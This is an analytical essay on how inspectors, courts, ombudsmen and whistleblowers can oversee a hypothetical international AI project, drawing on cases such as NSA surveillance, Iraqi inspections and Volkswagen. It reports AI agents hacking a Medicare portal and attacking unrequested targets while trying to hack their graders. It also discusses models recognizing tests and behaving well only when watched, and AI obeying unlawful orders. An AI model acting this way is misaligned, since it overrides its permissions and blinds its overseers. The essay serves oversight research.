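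### When overseers do not know there is anything to ask

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The government said at first that it did not believe the agent had seen personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI told the government about the break-in on September 10, 84 days later.

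OpenAI says it found the intrusion only in mid-August, roughly eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing old activity after a separate incident. It then took nearly four more weeks to disclose it, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give a full account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure.

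Australian officials heard nothing in either period, and could not have told one from the other. They were also worse off than the inspectors in Dye's model, who know what they have asked for. The officials had no reason to suspect an incident, so they could not conclude anything from the silence. A deadline for reporting incidents would have shortened the second period but not the first. Shortening the first would take a rule that made the company monitor its agents closely enough to notice what they did.

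The government then caused further delay. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency responsible read the email on September 11, notified Australia's cyber-intelligence service on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. The rules for the Joint AI Project should specify who must send a notification, who must receive it, and what the recipient must do with it.

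### A court that relied on the agency's own account

An organization can also mislead its overseers without fully realizing it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, misled the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court this way. The court's judges, who authorize secret surveillance, heard mainly from the government and had no staff inside the NSA to check its account.

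In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. NSA analysts could search the records only for numbers that they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In an order of March 2, 2009, Judge Reggie Walton found that the agency had broken this rule every day since the program began. An automated system compared incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers. In January 2009 only 1,935 of the list's 17,835 numbers met the court's standard, although the government had told the court that all of them did.

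The NSA explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system, and that staff had used the same terms to mean different things. Walton wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". He also observed that, with a program this large, the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor itself. For a time he required the NSA to get the court's approval for searches case by case, except in emergencies.

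A second case came in May 2011, when the government told the court that the NSA's internet surveillance had been picking up bundles of messages, some of them unrelated to any target. In an opinion of October 3, 2011, Judge John Bates wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the Court had been led to believe". He counted this as the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. To find out how much the NSA had collected improperly, its analysts read a random sample of about 50,000 bundles. Bates estimated from the results that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. He held that its rules for handling the bundles were unlawful, and the NSA had to change them.

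Unlike inspection panels and ombudsmen, this court could forbid the program, and its judges were willing to restrict what the NSA did. But in both cases they acted only after the government came forward, and by then the first violation had lasted more than two years. The court failed at the first step, obtaining information, and its power to restrict the program at the last step could not make up for that.

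The NSA's engineers had lost track of what their own system did, even though it was far simpler than a superhuman AI. The Joint AI Project's director might likewise sign an inaccurate description of the AI in good faith. Penalties for lying would not prevent this, because he would believe the description was accurate. The inspectors would need a way to compare his description with how the AI behaves.

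### Inspectors limited to declared sites

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly in the 1980s. Their job was to check that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was where Iraq said it was, and they generally found that it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. It did some of this work at undeclared plants and some at Tuwaitha, the nuclear center the inspectors were visiting, in buildings they did not enter.

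The inspectors' calculations were sound, but they covered only the sites Iraq had declared. The IAEA's agreements with member states allowed "special inspections" elsewhere, but the agency had never used them to look for undeclared facilities. It also had little reason to request one, because its routine visits were finding nothing wrong. Checking model fingerprints on the Joint AI Project's declared computers would miss a secret data center in the same way.

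The secret program came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq at first denied having an enrichment program. In June, inspectors acting on foreign intelligence photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program in July.

The IAEA then changed its rules for other countries. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The next year the agency demanded one in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two. Inspectors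 may take samples from surfaces, soil or water, which can reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. The IAEA also compares what a state declares with satellite images and information from other governments.

These changes gave inspectors evidence that the state had not selected. Inspectors still needed the state's consent, because the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Not everything leaves traces as uranium does. A large data center would be fairly hard to hide because it needs chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity, but a one-line instruction to an AI leaves no trace outside the computer that received it.

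### Which rights of access reduce the dependence

A right to receive regular reports doesn't make inspectors any less dependent on what the organization discloses, and neither does a right to visit listed sites, as Iraq shows. A right to request documents, which the European Ombudsman has, helps when inspectors know roughly what to ask for, but Australian officials would not have known to ask about June 18. Interviews add something if staff can speak for themselves, but EU officials speak to the Ombudsman on behalf of their institution, so the Ombudsman still hears the official account.

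Inspectors with employee-like access can see much more, and by browsing may find files they would never have thought to request. Such access can also prompt the organization to examine itself more closely. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that an earlier search had missed, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But if the organization controls what inspectors may publish, parliamentarians and the public have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without being able to check them.

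That second dependence can be reduced without publishing everything. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An inspector who has both versions can warn readers if a redaction is misleading. A second group of readers with clearance could also examine the full evidence. In Anthropic's case, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should want to see METR's full report and should subpoena the company. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI improving itself.) In the Joint AI Project, a few cleared members of the assembly committee could read the whole file and tell their colleagues whether it supported the panel's conclusion.

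Three other rights would directly reduce the inspectors' dependence on what the project discloses. The member states could require the project to run specified tests and keep specified records, so that having no evidence to show would itself be a breach. They could let the inspectors draw their own random samples from the logs. In 2011 the NSA's own analysts drew and read the sample, so the court had to trust their count. The member states could also let the inspectors enter places that are not on any list and question people the director does not control, such as electricity suppliers and chip makers.

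The negotiator's complaint shows why that last right is valuable. If the project's AI took her colleagues' messages from her government's own servers, those servers may hold a record of the intrusion that the director cannot redact. The panel could compare that record with the project's logs, and the director would find a mismatch hard to explain. If the AI was skilled enough to leave no record there, the inspectors would have only the project's logs and would have to establish for themselves whether those were complete.

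## Routine inspection

Even if the member states give the Joint AI Project's five inspectors full rights of access, the inspectors cannot look everywhere at once, so they have to choose where to look and how often. This is police-patrol oversight, and it works mostly by deterrence, because a director who expects visits may behave even on days when nobody comes.

### The inspection game

The director is thinking of breaking a rule. He gains g if the inspectors miss the violation and loses L if they catch it. They inspect with probability p, and an inspection uncovers the violation with probability d. The chance that they catch him is therefore p times d, and on average he can expect (1 − pd)g − pdL from cheating. Obeying the rule gets him nothing and costs him nothing, so he obeys if cheating is worth zero or less to him, which is when

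p ≥ g / (d(g + L)).

Suppose g is 1 and L is 9. If inspections always uncover a violation (d = 1), the inspectors need to come only 10 percent of the time. If the director hides violations well enough to lower d to 0.2, they need to come half the time. At 0.1 they must come every time, and below 0.1 even coming every time is not enough, because the required probability would be greater than 1.

| Chance that an inspection uncovers the violation (d) | How often inspectors must come if L = 9 | Penalty needed if they always come |
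|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 9 |
| 0.05 | No frequency is enough | 19 |
| 0.01 | No frequency is enough | 99 |

Member states could raise the penalty instead, but once it includes dismissal and prison, they have little left to threaten the director with. And if AI makes the violation more profitable, the penalty has to rise just to deter it as well as before.

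Repeat visits would overcome the limit if each had an independent chance of success. With d at 0.05, three such visits would expose the same violation about 14 percent of the time, enough to deter the director in this example. But if one inspector misses a hiding place, the next one who searches the same way will probably miss it too, in which case repeat visits add almost nothing to the first.

The formula assumes a fixed penalty and a violator who calculates whether breaking the rule is worthwhile. The NSA engineers who broke a court's rule without realizing it made no such calculation, so no penalty would have deterred them, though an inspection might have found their mistake. It is also unclear what L would be for a misaligned AI. Retraining it or switching it off might count as a loss, but a smaller one if it expected its developers to replace it soon anyway.

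Inspectors have incentives too. Suppose a visit costs the member states 1 and catching a violation is worth 20 to them. If fewer than one director in twenty cheats, even perfect inspections cost more than they recover, and a board that sets its budget year by year will be tempted to cut them. Directors then have reason to cheat again. Game theorists expect the violation rate to settle at 5 percent with perfect inspections, or 25 percent if d is only 0.2. George Tsebelis pointed out in 1989 that a heavier penalty leaves that rate unchanged, because the inspectors respond by visiting less often. Member states can avoid this problem by writing a minimum number of inspections into the treaty, so that visits continue even after a run of clean reports.

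### What AI does to the numbers

The volume of an AI's work lowers p. If the project's AI completes a million tasks a day and each of the five inspectors can read a hundred records a day, together they have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reading any particular record. Even if they recognized every violation they read, deterring a single forbidden act would take a penalty about 2,000 times the gain.

Random samples are far better at catching repeated violations than single ones. If the AI broke a rule in 1 percent of its tasks, a random sample of 500 tasks would include at least one violation more than 99 percent of the time. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident of catching the project in routine spying, but they would probably miss a single order to read one negotiator's messages. They could check a larger share of the records by using software to read them.

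An AI's speed could also make violations harder to catch in progress. Inspectors who visit weekly have six months to discover a violation that takes human staff that long, but an AI might start and finish it between two visits.

Preparing to deceive an inspector would also take less effort. People now have to tidy the files, agree on a story and remember it, and the effort discourages them. A capable AI could produce thousands of consistent documents in minutes. Nuclear inspectors sometimes give only two hours' notice, which is too little time to empty a building of machinery. It is enough time to alter records, but a copy held outside the project could expose the changes.

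The remaining quantity, d, falls if the AI can tell when inspectors are watching and behave well until they leave. Volkswagen used very simple software to detect emissions tests and fully turn on its cars' emissions controls only during them.

### Cars that recognized the test

American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected these tests from readings such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The cars ran their pollution controls fully only when the readings matched a test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

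The cars kept passing the tests for years. In the inspection game's terms, d was close to zero, and regulators could have tested every car in the country on those rollers without learning anything.

The researchers who exposed the problem used a different test. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the back. The council had hoped to show Europeans that diesels could meet strict American limits, and was not looking for fraud. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it.

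For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The scandal cost the company more than 30 billion euros, a loss it could hardly have expected at the outset. In 2014 Hyundai and Kia had settled a case over misstated fuel economy and emissions with a record civil penalty of $100 million, or about $83 a car. L in the formula is the loss the violator expects, which may be small for an organization that has never seen a large penalty.

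Volkswagen's engineers knew the test in advance and wrote software to recognize it, but an AI model can sometimes recognize a test that nobody has described to it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues published *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model they studied would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have become much more capable since.

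A model that recognizes a test might behave no differently, but inspectors cannot take good behavior in a recognizable test as evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Such behavior could hide either of the project's dangers. A director could order the AI to behave well for inspectors, as Volkswagen's managers did with their cars, or a misaligned AI could behave well for them without his knowledge.

Road tests worked because the cars could not detect that they were being measured. The equivalent for an AI is to study what it does in ordinary use, which outsiders can seldom do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why examining a finished model just before release is not enough: models can detect tests, a model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, and safety often depends on the procedures around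 a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything it does. Apollo Research tests AI models for a living and wants to do the embedded testing it recommends, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Volkswagen's record supports the conclusion.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside examiners inside AI companies. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer and that companies should slow down. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the software grading their performance. According to Apollo Research, that problem arose so early in development that tests of the final model could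 not have caught it.

Under the proposal, each leading company would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes station inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the plan and called on governments to require it of other companies.

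The essay gives a frank reason for wanting outsiders. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

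Embedding examiners changes several parts of the calculation at once. Because they are always there, the company has no visit to prepare for. They can look at models during training and everyday work, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested, so d should rise. They may also hear about problems in casual conversation. All of this assumes the examiners are independent enough to report what they find.

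### Gyges's objections and the replies

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The most serious objection is based on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for a government that can prosecute the people they inspect.

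Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people and has millions of users. Anthropic gives METR access as a favor and can ask it to leave if it becomes a nuisance.

The dispute is also about money. Gyges notes that METR accepts valuable free use of AI companies' models and has received $10 million through a RAND Corporation program. Coefficient Giving, which funds that program, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the $10 million was always meant for METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

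Anthropic's defenders can answer some of this. Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR used most of its free access for data analysis, Bot Mutiny reports. It can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from redactions, and has publicly criticized the company's evidence more than once. A captured evaluator would probably have been less critical, although this does not prove that METR is independent.

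The friendships are a harder problem to solve. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how AI tests go wrong and who neither hold equity in a company they assess nor depend on it. Few people have that expertise, and many of them have worked together, shared offices or become friends. Excluding everyone with social ties might leave evaluators who are independent but cannot understand what they see.

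In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed embedded evaluators among five principles for an AI law. A legal duty to admit examiners would make it much harder for companies to revoke their access, although the law would also have to say who chooses the examiners. Until such a law exists, the companies decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal.

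OpenAI's version shows how much discretion a voluntary promise leaves a company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but finds that the terms fall short of employee-level access. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They may not publish anything they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way.

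In an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. It saw its main job as developing the science of evaluation for others to use. METR has since gained much more access, but no more authority. Gyges seems right that METR can find things out and publish them but, unlike a bank supervisor, cannot give orders.

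### Whether resident inspectors become too friendly

Real bank supervisors have not always been a strong check either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine the New York Fed's failings. In his 2009 report, Beim described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. One person told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

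In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had stationed at Goldman Sachs seven months earlier. She had concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed denied that her dismissal was related to the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit. But in 2014 journalists published recordings she had secretly made, in which supervisors discuss how gently to raise a concern with the bank.

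Having many inspectors does not solve the problem. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the unit's figures out of routine reports and that the examiners had not asked for them. JPMorgan had roughly 260,000 employees, so there was one examiner for every 4,000. Six evaluators at a company of several thousand is a better ratio, so Gyges's comparison of headcounts is less damaging than it looks. But AI does much of the work at an AI company, and a headcount leaves that out.

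Inspectors can also see signs of danger without understanding them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and moves them on after at most seven years to keep them objective. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Congress's investigators reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had seen acid deposits and clogged air monitors but didn't know what they meant, and so didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have understood.

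Those inspectors had all the access they needed and no evident wish to protect the operator, but they lacked one piece of knowledge that someone else in their agency had. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about AI when she told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

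These are individual cases, and people write reports about the failures. But larger studies also suggest that familiarity makes inspections less effective. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that audit teams recorded fewer violations when a member had audited the same factory before.

But having no inspectors nearby is worse. In 1983 the office that supervised savings banks in Texas and neighboring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisors did not go with it. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the savings banks the office oversaw then took more risks and failed more often.

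An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the organizations they audit don't choose or pay them and others check their work. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

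The Joint AI Project's member states could copy most of this. They could assign examiners by lot from a pool that the director does not control, pay them from a separate fund, and send a second team to repeat some of the work. They could also rotate the examiners, but a new examiner needs months to learn how a large AI project works, and the project may have changed by then, so the terms should overlap.

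Routine inspection would not help much with a single order to read a negotiator's messages. An examiner who works down the hall from the director will probably never open the log entry for that order. But a staff member who has seen the order would at least know whom to tell.

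## Complaints, whistleblowers and refusals by staff

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on people to report abuses, can expose an abusive order that inspectors would never find by searching. But someone has to notice the abuse and be willing to report it, and the inspectors need a reason to believe the report.

### Why legislators wait for complaints

In the early 1980s many scholars thought the US Congress was neglecting its duty to oversee federal agencies, because its members spent so little time examining them. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members preferred to respond to complaints, and had good reasons to. A legislator who goes looking for violations spends much of her time on decisions that harmed nobody, and voters rarely thank her for it. She also misses violations, because she can examine only a small sample. If she waits for complaints, the people affected do the searching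 at their own expense, and each problem she fixes is one that some voter cares about.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms usually worked better for Congress as a whole, too. Laws often state their goals vaguely, so a legislator reading an agency's decisions may not be able to tell whether one violates those goals. A complaint shows her whom the decision hurt and how, and gives her a chance to make the law clearer. McCubbins and Schwartz accepted that alarms favor the concerns of individuals and organized groups over those of the general public, but did not think this was necessarily a fault.

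On this view, a legislature that holds few hearings may still be overseeing agencies well, because officials know that the people they harm will complain. For these alarms to work, legislators must first ensure that people have enough information to notice a harm, legal standing (the right to bring a complaint), and an office that will respond. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* cites data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach suggesting that Congress later came to use patrols more often than it responded to alarms, at least in the areas of domestic policy he studied.

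If the Joint AI Project's ombudsman received no complaints for a year, she could not tell from that alone whether the project was behaving well or the complaints system was not working.

### When a complaint is worth believing

People who complain may be mistaken or lying. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, modeled a legislator who must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing its effects. An informed outsider tells her whether it is better or worse than the existing policy, and the outsider may lie. They found four conditions that help her learn from the message:

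- The outsider pays a penalty if someone exposes a lie.
- Someone may be able to verify the message.
- Somebody who knows the facts has done something costly that she can observe.
- The outsider probably wants the same outcome as she does.

Except in extreme cases, no single condition is essential or enough on its own. If all four conditions are missing, the legislator learns nothing from the alarm. If patrols also require too many resources, she has in effect handed over her authority.

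The first two conditions work together. Suppose a rival company is considering telling the inspection panel, falsely, that the project is hiding a dangerous model. If the company faces a penalty of 40 and a 10 percent chance of being exposed, the expected penalty is 4, so a lie that would gain it less than 4 is not worth telling. The panel can therefore conclude, before checking anything, that either the complaint is true or the company had at least 4 to gain from lying. If the evidence is so technical that the panel has only a 1 percent chance of exposing the lie, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 and the panel learns much less from the complaint.

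Lupia and McCubbins illustrate the third condition with an agency that has to give something up to make a proposal. An agency that gives up a lot probably wants a large change. Similarly, an engineer who risks her career to report the director is more believable than one who risks nothing.

In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) point out that students complain about unexpectedly low grades but not about unexpectedly high ones. If the project's AI gave slanted advice, the ombudsman would likewise hear from governments that lost by it, and probably not from those that gained. Cameron and Gordon also describe research on American courts, which found that a judge who dissents too readily may teach the higher court to ignore her. In their own analysis of elections, challengers can give voters very useful warnings about an incumbent, but only if voters can verify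 them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss the warnings as fake.

*Comment on Lupia & McCubbins* (1994) contrasts organized and unorganized groups. Organized groups already have expertise and would damage their reputation by lying, while unorganized groups must first work out what the agency is doing and have no reputation to protect. A national cybersecurity agency could therefore raise a much more credible alarm about the project than a private citizen.

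### Flooding the complaints office

AI makes plausible complaints almost effortless to write. Suppose the ombudsman can investigate 50 complaints a year and receives 100, of which 20 are genuine. If she chose at random, she would investigate about ten genuine ones. If someone used AI to submit 9,900 convincing fakes a year, she would expect to reach one genuine complaint every ten years. The director, or a hostile state that wanted to discredit the project, could do this without suppressing any complaints.

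Something similar has already happened by accident. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who reported security flaws. In 2025 fewer than one report in twenty described a real flaw, partly because people were submitting AI-written reports without checking them, and the developers ended the payments in January 2026. American police have long had the same trouble with burglar alarms, more than 90 percent of which are false. Some police forces stop responding to an address after too many false alarms, and a burglar who knew this could set off the alarm repeatedly until the police stopped coming.

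The ombudsman could deter fake complaints by requiring a refundable deposit or proof of identity. But these requirements would also discourage people who are poor or afraid to be identified, and the frightened ones may have the most to tell. It might be better to let a lawyer, union or journalists' association submit complaints for people who wish to stay anonymous. The intermediary would know who the complainant was and would lose credibility by passing on baseless complaints. The ombudsman could also use AI to sort complaints, though the project's own AI would presumably be better at writing fakes than the ombudsman's AI would be at detecting them.

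### Harms that nobody outside notices

Some abuses produce no complaints because nobody affected knows about them. Intelligence agencies are the best existing example. *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (Zegart, 2011) quotes a 1996 congressional report that describes the direct effect of intelligence on most citizens as "largely unfelt or unseen". Few voters or interest groups press legislators to attend to intelligence. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the committee on foreign affairs held 104. Zegart blames Congress as well as secrecy, because becoming an expert on intelligence does little to help members win elections.

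Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, conclude that "fire alarms", which rely on outsiders to report problems, are a flawed way to oversee intelligence agencies because so few outsiders are in a position to raise one. Washington Post journalists were able to discover bad conditions at an army hospital, but journalists cannot walk into an intelligence agency. Congress therefore depends on leaks, such as the one that allowed the New York Times to report in 2005 that the NSA was monitoring international calls and emails without warrants.

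The budget negotiator noticed a problem only because the director kept anticipating her government's position. A superhuman AI could advise him to lose a few arguments on purpose so that she never became suspicious. Other harms would be spread too thinly to trace. If the AI's advice tilted contracts slightly toward the director's home country, each of the other nineteen states would lose a little and could attribute the loss to chance.

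Rules on standing can make this worse. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government would monitor them. The surveillance was secret, so they had no way to show this. But two years later, in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights let a Russian editor challenge his country's phone-tapping system without proving that anyone had tapped his phone, because Russian law gave him no effective way to find out.

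The project's member states could adopt the European approach and let anyone with a reasonable suspicion complain. They could also give outsiders data. The EU already requires very large online platforms to open some of their data to approved researchers who study the risks the platforms create. With the project's contract awards and the losing bids, a statistician might spot a bias that no single government could see. But she could not detect one secret order, so the panel also needs someone inside the project who can.

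### How the law protects insiders

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes what insiders at AI companies have risked. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining about broad confidentiality agreements. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

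As of August 2026, Congress had not passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers. A bill introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law.

California has had such a law since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the state's AI safety law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. Winshell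 (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years, which could narrow the protections further, depending on its final wording.

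The European Union has broader protection. Since August 2, 2026, its general whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They may report internally or go straight to the authorities, who normally have three months to tell them what action was taken. Whistleblowers may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. EU countries must punish people who knowingly make false reports, which corresponds to the penalty for lying in Lupia and McCubbins's model.

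Under the directive, a court also presumes that a dismissal following a protected report was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. California law moves the burden of proof to the employer only after the employee has shown that the report contributed to the dismissal. The burden matters because an employer's stated motive is very hard for an employee to disprove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies.

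These laws might not help the Joint AI Project's staff. The EU directive does not override rules on classified information, and the AI Act exempts AI used solely for military or national security purposes. International organizations usually have immunity from national courts, so their staff depend on internal rules and tribunals. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official, gave French authorities a confidential UN report about soldiers sexually abusing children in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him the following year. A UN tribunal lifted the suspension within weeks and investigators later cleared him, but he resigned in 2016. The project's treaty would have to create its own whistleblower rights, including the right to take classified evidence to the panel and to appeal to judges the director did not appoint.

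### When AI replaces the staff who might object

Laws that protect staff who report wrongdoing or refuse orders do little if AI has replaced those staff. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Once AI can do those jobs, a leader could replace these people with systems that obey only him or a small group. Davidson and colleagues call this singular loyalty. It is open, unlike a secret loyalty, which the system's creators hide.

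Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to follow leaders' unlawful orders by default, because there will be pressure to make the systems obey the law. But they think it could still happen, for several reasons. Leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, even if they have no plan to seize power. It is also hard to specify when an AI should disobey, because leaders have legitimate authority, and laws, ethics and instructions can conflict. In a war or other emergency, fewer people may examine what a government deploys.

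In one of their scenarios, an AI project trains a system to replace senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to observe ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that this would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but legal orders, including some that could later help someone seize power. The Joint AI Project could easily end up with such a system without anyone intending a coup.

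South Korea provides recent evidence that refusals matter. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which the National Assembly could end by a majority vote, and sent troops to the assembly. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. A colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he too was ordered to remove legislators, and that he told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge on the way to the assembly. Another officer held up the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. At about 1 a.m., 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law.

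Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* concludes that the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that legislators had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Since both happened at once, it is hard to know whether the refusals would have been enough without the crowds.

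Human refusal is not reliable. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The two refusals still mattered, because the public outcry that followed forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. An AI that replaced all three officials might have dismissed the prosecutor without any visible disagreement.

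Developers could instead train AI to refuse such orders, perhaps more consistently than people do. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. In it, the company notes that people seizing power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or official might. But copies of one model are likely to react to an order the same way. A director who found a wording that got one copy to comply could use it on thousands, while Yoon needed the cooperation of officers who made separate decisions.

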